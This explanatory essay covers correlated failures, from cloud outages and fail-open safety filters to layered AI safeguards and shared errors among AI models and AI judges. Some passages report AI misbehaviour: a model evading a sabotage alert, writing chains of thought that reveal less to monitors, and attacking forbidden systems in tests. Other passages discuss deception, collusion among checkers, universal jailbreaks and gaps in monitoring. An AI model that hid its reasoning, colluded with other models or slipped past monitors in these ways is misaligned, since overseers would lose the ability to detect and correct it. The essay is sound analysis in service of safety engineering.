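The count also depends on what reporters consider news. United's problem affected fewer than 150 flights, and on an ordinary Monday few people outside the airline would have heard of it. After the ground stop, it became part of a pattern. If reporters lower the bar so that two outages a week qualify, weeks with five or more will turn up nearly three times a year by chance alone. (Both rates are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the real one.)

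Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, offered a common explanation for the outages. He said that AI models have found thousands of software flaws, so organizations are installing fixes much faster than before, and hurried fixes break things. This could well be causing more outages, but it should do so over months, so it doesn't explain why five came in one week. It also doesn't match the FAA's findings, since Bedford's account involves a router and a bad line, not a security fix.

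A specific link between the victims, such as a shared supplier or an update that arrived shortly before each failure, would be evidence of a common cause, but nobody has reported one. Cloudflare's engineers had faced the same problem on a smaller scale when their status page failed during their own outage.

Microsoft's failure was partly a coincidence. Deutscher reports that the company found two separate bugs in its network software, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and one that appeared the day before the outage. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, lists a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and a shortage of capacity for an unrelated reason. The two accounts don't match exactly, but in both, unrelated faults overlapped. A bug that lasts three months is about ninety times as likely to overlap with a separate one-day problem as a bug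 that engineers fix within a day. Once Microsoft's servers were overloaded, all the organizations that relied on them lost email at the same time, which for them was a common-cause failure.

### Remedies and where they stop working

The standard safeguard against a bad update is **staged release**, in which the operator sends the update to a small share of machines, waits, and continues only if those machines keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of its customers' machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases content files in stages and lets customers delay them.

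But staging reveals only the faults that appear during the wait. In May 2025 Google released new code for the system that checks requests to its cloud services, region by region, and nothing went wrong because no request had yet used the faulty part. On June 12 somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds, rather than in stages, and the code crashed in every region.

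Releasing a security update gradually limits the damage if the update is faulty, but it leaves the remaining customers open to attack for longer. Cloudflare faced this conflict on December 5, 2025, while protecting customers against a newly published flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. It introduced the main change gradually, but engineers turned off an internal testing tool through a system that updates the whole network in seconds. Turning off the tool exposed an old bug, and sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for 25 minutes.

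**Rollback**, or returning to the previous version, needs a working connection to the machines, which CrowdStrike lost as soon as they crashed. In Cloudflare's November outage, most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare filter that had failed.

Operators can also divide a service into **cells**, separate copies that each serve some of the customers, so that a failure stays within one cell. Cloud regions work roughly like this. Cells can still fail together through anything they share, including software and location. After the Virginia failure, Amazon switched off its DNS automation worldwide because the other regions ran the same software and could have hit the same race condition. Haranas reports that drone strikes hit several AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and customers had to move their work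 elsewhere.

Cells also protect only customers who pay to use more than one. In October 2026 a cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's three groups of data centers in London. A logic error in the switchgear controls delayed the return of power, and the failure affected banks, courts and hospitals for about six hours, although the other two groups kept power.

Some systems can **keep running on their last good state** when an update is missing or invalid. Cloudflare said after its November outage that it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and later promised to fall back on a known good state if one was corrupt. Falling back would have helped in that outage, since the file from ten minutes earlier was fine. But it only works if the system knows which state was good. In October 2025 a bad configuration reached Azure Front door, a Microsoft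 service that directs web traffic, and the servers did not crash until some minutes after receiving it. By then the configuration had passed the automatic checks and, according to Microsoft's review, the system had saved it as the last known good copy. Old data can also be dangerous, as when a door lock that keeps using yesterday's staff list admits someone fired this morning.

The most expensive remedy is a second provider. It helps a great deal if the two providers are separate, but a customer may be unable to check whether they are. When Google's cloud failed in June 2025, part of Cloudflare failed too, because one of its central storage services kept data with an outside cloud company. A business that had moved some of its work from Google to Cloudflare for safety could have lost both. Cloudflare's engineers knew about the dependence, but customers would not have found it in the companies'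 price lists.

### When an AI safeguard cannot be reached

AI services depend on the same cloud and network providers. The search service Perplexity went down with AWS in October 2025, and a month later ChatGPT and Claude both became unreachable for many users when an oversized file caused Cloudflare to fail. A company that kept Claude as its backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, even though they are different models from different developers. In the Google failure of June 2025, requests to the AI models that Cloudflare hosts also failed, because Cloudflare used the affected storage to route them.

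Microsoft's outage in November 2026 took down its Copilot assistant. Haranas also names OpenAI and Anthropic among the affected organizations, though that doesn't mean their models stopped. The outage included Outlook and Teams, so people at any AI company that sent its safety alerts through those programs would have missed them, even if the monitoring worked well. AI services also have plenty of failures of their own. Haranas's list of the year's ten biggest outages includes a series at Claude in August and one at Google's Gemini.

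An outage of the AI model itself is mostly a nuisance rather than a danger, because a model that nobody can reach can't do much harm. It is worse if the model keeps running while its safeguards are down. Suppose a separate program on another company's servers checks each answer before the user sees it. If those servers don't respond, the main software can either fail closed, blocking every answer until the check returns, or fail open, letting every answer through.

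During an outage on June 12, 2025, one Cloudflare safeguard failed closed and the company switched another to let traffic through. Its Access service, which controls who can use a company's internal applications, fails closed by design, so when it could not retrieve users' identities, it refused every login that required one. For the challenges that distinguish people from automated programs, Cloudflare used an emergency switch to let visitors through, accepting that attackers might be able to reuse old passes. Google, whose failure had started the outage, said it would change its checking system to fail open. That is reasonable for a system that mainly enforces quotas, but would be a poor choice for one that screens requests about nerve agents.

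The choice changes how sharing a host affects safeguards. For example, an AI service might handle 10 million requests a day and pass each through two filters, with each filter unreachable for 1 request in 1,000.

| | Filters on separate hosts | Filters on one host |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open: requests that no filter checks | about 10 a day | about 10,000 a day |
| Fail closed: requests blocked by an outage | about 20,000 a day | about 10,000 a day |

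Sharing a host makes unchecked requests a thousand times more common if the filters fail open. When they fail closed, it doesn't reduce safety and it halves the number of customers who get an error, so an operator who looks only at complaints has a reason to put all the filters on one host. That arrangement is safe until somebody switches the filters to fail open, perhaps during a long outage with angry customers.

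Failing open also helps attackers, who can try to overload a filter and then send what it would have blocked. Failing closed can also be dangerous once people depend on a system. The FAA could hold aircraft on the ground, but not the 3,500 already in the air. Similarly, a chatbot can safely refuse to answer, but an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do more harm by stopping than by finishing.

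As a compromise between the two, a developer can keep a simpler filter on the same machine as the model for use when the main one is out of reach. The software can also let harmless actions continue and hold risky ones for a person to approve, as long as that person's login and messages don't depend on the host that failed. Engineers can test these arrangements with little effort by cutting the connection to each safeguard and watching what gets through. They should also slow the connection, because an overloaded filter often answers late instead of not at all, and the software's time limit then determines whether the answer is used.

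## AI developers adopt layered safeguards: what the layers share

Besides running an AI model's safeguards on a shared host, developers may build and test them with the same models, data, rules and people. One of the fullest public accounts of this is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 as its first model with what the company calls Critical hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

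### The layers around GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safeguards have to stop people from misusing Astra. They also have to stop Astra from taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, a problem developers call misalignment.

The safeguards start with the training data. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI filters this text, partly to reduce personal information, and it adjusted the mix to make Astra better behaved.

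The next layer is training in how to behave. OpenAI uses examples to teach its models to follow a set of written rules, the Model Spec, and to refuse dangerous requests. It also trains them to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping anyway. Automated attackers, such as a model called GPT-Red, write many of these prompts. On one set of hacking jailbreaks, with the other safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

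If Astra doesn't refuse, classifiers may still block the answer. These programs sort their input into categories, here harmless and suspicious. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read the conversation, and others read Astra's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Fast classifiers scan every conversation for biological, chemical or hacking topics and pass anything they flag to a slower AI model, the safety reasoner, which decides whether to block it.

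A separate monitor checks Astra's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) for misalignment, and it can pause or end a task. OpenAI adopted this kind of monitoring after incidents with a model that worked for long periods, because it wanted to check where a whole sequence of actions was leading as well as whether each action was allowed. The monitor runs alongside Astra, so harm can happen before it steps in. It doesn't cover Chat Completions, an interface for programmers in which Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

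Before release, OpenAI and outside testers attack the model and its safeguards, a practice known as red-teaming. Four private firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that could be used to get help with writing exploits, and then added defenses against them. After release, OpenAI can restrict or ban suspicious accounts, and it reserves the most sensitive abilities for vetted users.

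Only some of these safeguards are generic. The misalignment monitor is fairly close to generic, since it looks for many kinds of unauthorized behavior. The fast classifiers are more like a sea wall than a backup generator, because they look for particular dangers that OpenAI has listed.

### How developers justify layering

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI doubts that any single measure will make AI safe. It therefore stacks defenses, as aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving cars do, so that "all of them would need to fail for a safety incident to occur". OpenAI says that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, and that stacking them lowers the odds that a failure will get through.

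The size of that benefit depends on how much the gaps overlap, which OpenAI does not quantify. OpenAI says it tests the safeguards end to end as well as individually, which can reveal some of the overlap.

Anthropic's reasoning is similar. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for four layers, each meant to catch misuse that got past the earlier ones: limits on access, classifiers that check prompts and answers immediately, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The company has since rewritten the policy to require published reports on its models' risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, includes rules for outside review of those reports.

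Google DeepMind explicitly appeals to defense in depth when it discusses misuse, according to Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2026). A Google report described by AI Magazine (2026) also proposes limiting access to dangerous capabilities, improving oversight and building defense in depth across "entire ecosystems". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that have adopted written safety policies like Anthropic's since the first version of Anthropic's policy in 2023.

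OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's own alignment as the "primary lever" against misaligned behavior, with monitoring as an additional layer. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that monitoring cannot replace good alignment and that OpenAI wants future models never to trigger the monitors.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, on the blog thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, measurable, named threats. Mowshowitz also doubts its premise that ordinary layered defenses will be enough for High-level threats and probably for Critical ones. OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

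### Fewer chances than layers

Counting layers overstates how many chances OpenAI has to stop a harmful answer. The safety reasoner checks only what a faster classifier has flagged, so it never checks anything the classifier misses. If each stage misses 5% of the harmful answers it receives, the two together miss 9.75%. Two independent layers with the same miss rate that each checked every answer would miss 0.25%.

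The two-stage design saves money and reduces false alarms, but it isn't redundancy. The first stage does have some redundancy, because several classifiers run in parallel and any one of them can raise the alarm. Anthropic's 2024 plan had a similar two-stage design, in which a small Claude model would scan content cheaply and trigger a larger one if it found anything suspicious.

Account enforcement also depends on the monitors, since OpenAI investigates accounts that its monitoring systems flag. An ordinary user who asks for help with a pathogen therefore faces roughly two obstacles at the time of the request: Astra's refusal and the chain of classifiers.

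OpenAI also argues that, for biological weapons, a single answer getting past one layer is less worrying because an attacker would probably need help with many steps. If each request had a 1 in 10 chance of success and the attacker needed five answers with one try at each, the attacker would succeed 1 time in 100,000. But that figure holds only if the requests succeed or fail independently. A universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many different requests, could get all five answers. OpenAI gives universal jailbreaks special attention and thinks some probably exist for any model of this kind.

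### What the layers have in common

The table separates the sharing that OpenAI or Anthropic has described from what one can reasonably infer.

| Shared element | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | OpenAI's activation classifiers read Astra's own activations. Anthropic planned to use Claude models to monitor Claude. | OpenAI's live monitors are close relatives of Astra. |
| Training data | Anthropic planned to update its classifiers with data from its other layers. | OpenAI's models and monitors learned from much of the same pretraining text. |
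| Written behavior rules | OpenAI uses its safety policies to train refusals, block answers and rate jailbreaks. | A danger missing from the policies could pass all three. |
| AI graders | OpenAI used one of its monitors to score Astra's alignment. | The grader and the live monitors overlook similar things. |
| Test sets | OpenAI used some of the same attacker models to train Astra and to test it. | Attacks that these models never try go untested in several layers. |
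| Staff | One OpenAI advisory group reviews the reports on both capabilities and safeguards. | The same people design several layers. |
| Assumptions about generalization | OpenAI tests whether good behavior carries over to new situations. | Refusals, classifiers and monitors all become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. |

OpenAI has tried to reduce some of this sharing. It trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This is the clearest sign in the system card that the company has thought about common causes. For its fixed jailbreak tests, it took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. Both steps should help, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately, and their programs still failed on the same inputs.

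The written rules resemble the specification in those software experiments, which was the most common source of shared faults. If OpenAI's policies don't mention a dangerous technique, Astra may explain it, the safety reasoner may let the answer through, and a tester may not count it as a failure. The monitors block some risky help that OpenAI doesn't train Astra to refuse, so the overlap is only partial, but the monitors and Astra's training may still share an omission.

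The advisory group links the safeguards less closely than it may appear to. OpenAI has it review both reports because separate reviewers could not easily judge the remaining risk as a whole. A mistake by the group could affect the release decision, but it would not make a classifier and a refusal fail on the same request.

The shared base model is a more serious matter because a new model can change several layers at once. Astra is better than Sol at staying within its instructions, but it is harder to monitor. It tends to write shorter chains of thought that leave out evidence a monitor needs, and it can also control what it writes in them. In one test, OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of about the same length, Astra followed them 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. When OpenAI told Astra to hide sabotage,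 the model sometimes avoided triggering the alert that would have paged the security team.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because its tests showed better alignment. But some of those tests relied on monitoring. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding work with each model, and a monitor scored the results, partly by reading the chain of thought. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of this drop may be misbehavior that the monitor missed.

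A difference in how often the monitor catches misbehavior is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the models, because the monitor would have to catch Astra's serious misbehavior less than half as often as Sol's. OpenAI also has evidence from the models' actions. In a test with very difficult hacking problems, Sol launched a substantial attack on forbidden systems 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The two kinds of evidence carry different weight, and only the test results are independent of how openly Astra reasons.

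Limits on access share the least with the other layers, because checking who a customer is doesn't depend on Astra's training or on an AI grader. But someone who steals a vetted customer's account can get past the check, and OpenAI lists account theft among the threats it plans for. The check also doesn't protect against a misaligned model working for an honest customer.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

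In a paper first posted in October 2025, the researchers Dung and Mai asked whether techniques for making AI systems behave well would fail under the same conditions. They wrote that they knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. The version in the July 2026 conference proceedings has the same table of results.

Ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together only once in 10 billion times if their failures were independent. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10, making them less reliable than a single technique that fails 1 time in 100.

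The beta factor, the share of each technique's failures that strike all ten at once, describes the cases between these extremes. If it were 5%, the chance of a joint failure would be about 1 in 200, or 50 million times the chance if the techniques failed independently. If it were 10%, the ten together would be no better than the one good technique.

Three of the techniques that Dung and Mai compare adjust a pretrained model with feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behavior more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI does some or all of the rating, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outperform it. All three are cheap and fit the way companies already train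 models.

The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals.

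Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They consider seven:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety, whether in money or in lost performance.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden leaps.
- **Early deception:** a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims.
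- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing one.
- **Bad generalization:** good behavior in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations.

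In the table below, X means that the failure mode threatens the technique, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear.

| | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | – | – | – | ? | – | X | X |
| Capability jumps | X | X | X | X | – | ? | – |
| Early deception | X | X | X | – | X | – | – |
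| Collusion | – | X | X | X | – | ? | – |
| Emergent misalignment | X | X | X | X | – | – | – |
| Hard evaluation | X | X | X | X | – | – | – |
| Bad generalization | X | X | X | X | X | – | X |

The three cheap techniques share five failure modes. They differ only on collusion, which doesn't threaten RLHF because people provide the feedback. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same ways as the others, and that developers should keep some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

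They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Early deception can defeat representation engineering, but debate could expose it. Representation engineering also avoids four or five of the problems that threaten debate. Together, the two cover six of the seven failure modes. The exception is bad generalization, although one passage in the paper's discussion wrongly implies that representation engineering avoids that too.

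Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair in the table that covers all seven failure modes. But nobody knows whether developers could combine Scientist AI with today's methods. Cost also differs from the other failure modes, because a developer that finds Scientist AI too expensive won't build it and will be left with representation engineering alone.

### A shared failure mode is not yet a joint failure

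The table is based on reasoning rather than experiment. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, say that neither list is complete, and expect later evidence to change the results. They offer it to show that such an analysis is possible.

The paper's table and text disagree in two places. The table lists neither early deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but the text says it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which undermines the claim that it and Scientist AI have the fewest. The text also counts capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. Neither discrepancy affects the three cheap techniques.

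The choice of failure modes matters more, because Dung and Mai deliberately picked general ones, which can affect many techniques, and left out those specific to one. They omitted, for example, the risk that debate fails because people are easier to persuade of falsehoods than of truths. This choice was sensible for a search for common causes, but it makes the proportion of X's in the table a poor measure of how much of each technique's total risk is shared with the others.

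The table also weights every failure mode equally, although one may be nearly certain and another very unlikely. A technique that usually works under a condition gets the same X as one that always fails under it.

Suppose early deception has a 20% chance of occurring, and two techniques each fail 30% of the time when it does and never otherwise. Each technique then fails 6% of the time overall, and multiplying those rates would give a joint failure rate of 0.36%. If early deception is the only link between their failures, the true rate is 1.8%, five times higher. If they also fail in exactly the same cases of deception, which Dung and Mai's table would not show, the rate is 6% and the second technique adds no protection.

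An empty row doesn't prove independence either, because two techniques with no X in common could still fail together through a coding error or a rule somebody forgot to write.

Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety testing and limits on access, but call such measures promising additions because they differ so much from training techniques. Judging by their failure modes, some of these measures seem to differ more than others. An AI monitor could fall behind a much more capable model, collude with it, or generalize badly, so it shares several weaknesses with the cheap training techniques. An identity check has none of these weaknesses, but it helps only against misuse. A monitor from another developer might share fewer weaknesses with the model it watches, depending on how often models from different developers make the same mistakes.

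## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A developer can have one AI model check another, or let several vote. Either arrangement helps only if the models' errors differ, because a checker that shares a mistake will approve it. In the closest test of this, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents instead of student programmers. They gave the agents the original specification of the anti-missile program and kept the original rules for accepting and testing the results.

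### AI agents as programmers

Ron and colleagues used 23 models, each running in one of five coding systems, and asked each to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case acceptance test. Most of the other 21 programs were missing or crashed, and only four gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 passing programs on the same million random inputs.

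The programs were generally reliable, and 27 of them never failed. But two or more failed on the same input 429 times, when about 115 such coincidences would be expected if failures were independent. That comparison understates the dependence, because a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for about three-quarters of the expected coincidences. The 17 Rust programs had 419 coincident failures, when about 5 would be expected.

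Nearly all of the coincident failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the program's conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

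Ron and colleagues also worked out how every possible group of three programs would have done under a majority vote. The average program failed 387 times in a million, and the average triple 131 times. Of the 17,296 triples, 11,844 never failed. If every program had failed independently at the average rate, p, a majority of the three would have been wrong with probability

3p² = 3 × 0.000387² ≈ 0.00000045

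or 0.45 times in a million. The true figure is about 290 times higher.

Most triples never failed, and nearly all the rest failed on about 419 inputs, the ones affected by the circle mistake. The average is therefore misleading, since hardly any triple failed 131 times. The totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs sharing that mistake. If so, 5,406 triples would contain at least two of the 18, and the average over all triples would be 131, as in the experiment. Voting removed almost every other fault, including those of the terrible program, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two members of a triple had made it.

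That still supports Les Hatton's argument for buying several versions of a program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 times for the worst group of three. The chance of a flawless result improved much less, from 56% with one program to 68% with three.

These results come from one small, famous problem, and the models' training data may have included accounts of the 1986 experiment. Each configuration produced only one program, so another run would give somewhat different numbers.

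### Choosing the same wrong answer

Most of the evidence on correlated errors comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. For each pair, it measured how often the two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

In a comparison of 71 models on 14,042 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

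These chance levels are probably too low because they assume that all wrong options are equally tempting. People who write exams try to include wrong answers that look right, so two students who have never met will often choose the same one. Some of the excess agreement therefore comes from the questions and would appear with any test-takers.

Kim and colleagues also looked at which models agreed most. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to share more errors, as one would expect. But so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is awkward for anyone assembling a panel, because the accurate models are the ones worth including. (A very accurate model has few errors left, and these may fall mostly on trick questions and faulty answer keys, which would push up the agreement between good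 models.)

Shared errors also distort results when one model grades another. A judge without an answer key accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

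Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this effect with a score for how alike two models are. In its simplest form the score is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they really agree on 91%, they have half of the possible excess and score 0.5. The full version, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes account of how confident each model is.

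Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. The usual precaution of barring models from judging themselves doesn't solve this bias.

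In training experiments, a strong model learned more from a weaker supervisor if the two made different mistakes. But across the models studied, mistakes became more alike as ability rose. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent just as people find it harder to check the work themselves.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, and still found substantial correlation between their errors. On a mixed set of questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families, so changing supplier helped only a little.

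### How many votes a panel is worth

Statisticians have a simple way to convert correlation into lost votes. If k judges have errors with an average pairwise correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families. Their task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

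All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help either, because those judges tended to fail on the same items. A second study of AI judges, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), found that ten models with openly available weights were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

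The equivalent number of independent models is even lower in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three forecasts equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. According to Spiro, the correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

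That comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If three forecasters each give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three have an error of −0.7, though none of them has made a mistake. Some of the correlation therefore comes from uncertainty about the world, and Spiro did not separate out that part. But the models did share at least one real fault, because they all overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

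A majority vote among AI models can fail when they make the same mistakes, as a benchmark on Colombian law shows. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote could not identify which model was right.

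Kohli's panels did little better against their best members:

| Task | Models | Vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (Kohli) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
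| Better of two answers (Kohli) | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

(The 98% for Colombian law is a rough calculation that gives all 15 models their average accuracy of about 75%. Kohli's predictions use each judge's own pattern of errors.)

Correlated errors were only part of the reason the votes lost. The legal panel included models that were right less than 60% of the time, and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. The panel's vote still beat its average member by about ten percentage points. Picking the best model requires grading all of them on questions with known answers, which someone using AI on a new kind of problem may not have. A vote is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which model to trust, but it is far less accurate than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

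A developer also can't work out from pairwise correlations how often every model will fail at once, which is what matters if any one of several checkers can raise the alarm. Suppose three models each fail on half of a set of questions, and each pair fails together on a quarter of the set, as independence predicts. With those same pairwise figures, all three could fail together on a quarter of the questions, if the third always fails when the first two both do, or on none, if it never does.

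Chen tested 67 AI models on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used the correlation between every pair of AI models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but the statistical model also predicted too few shared failures in a test on writing code.

### Hard questions or similar models?

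Zinner (2026) argues in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, a self-published working paper, that the models are mostly not alike underneath. Zinner collected the results of 395 models on 27,842 questions and found a high median similarity of 0.498 on the CAPA scale. Zinner then used a statistical model to adjust for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero.

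The two figures measure slightly different things, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared. Zinner also had ten models answer the same 1,500 new questions. A small correlation of about 0.07 remained after the adjustment, but most of the agreement seems to occur because some questions are hard for nearly every model.

Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function is the chance that a randomly chosen program or model gets a particular input wrong. It explains why adjusting for difficulty doesn't eliminate joint failures. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with 5% of models getting each one wrong, and half are hard, with 45% getting each one wrong. Within each group, the models' errors are independent, so an analyst who adjusts for difficulty will correctly report a correlation of zero.

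Even so, two of these models fail together on 10.25% of all questions, compared with the 6.25% expected from multiplying their failure rates. Ten such models all fail together about 180 times as often as the same calculation would suggest. A company that relies on those ten models faces these joint failures however their cause is classified.

The remedy depends on why the models make the same mistake. Replacing one of them with a less similar model will help if they share a quirk, but if the question is simply hard, the replacement will probably get it wrong too. In that case, it would make more sense to identify hard questions and send them elsewhere, perhaps to a person with time to think or to ordinary software that does the calculation exactly.

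But Zinner estimated each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, they will all get a question about it wrong, and the question will be counted as hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) investigated this problem in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by adding question difficulty to an analysis of the data that Kim and colleagues had used (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers). Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

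They then repeated the analysis with only OpenAI's models. These presumably have a lot in common, yet the calculation found almost no correlation between them because, with only similar models to compare, it attributed all their agreement to the questions. As the researchers added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's reappeared. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement. An adjusted correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that models are different, particularly if the comparison included no very different models.

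To measure difficulty without using the models, Kohli looked at how much the 100 human readers disagreed about each pair of sentences. This measure explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer scale. The nine judges also shared a specific bias. In about half of the mistakes that all nine made, they labeled the pair a contradiction when most people had not.

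Zinner and Kohli can both be right. The questions that many models get wrong may be especially hard for language models but not ambiguous to people. (Disagreement among readers is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since they can all agree on the answer to a question that took effort.) If so, a human reviewer adds more than another model would, at least on cases that people find easy. Kohli estimates that ten human readers are equivalent to four to six independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine AI judges.

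A question can also be hard for every model because they all lack the same information. Some of the worst-answered questions about Colombian law concerned a government resolution that the models had not been given, or a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. Using different models would not have helped with the missing resolution, but giving them the document might have.

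### Algorithmic monoculture

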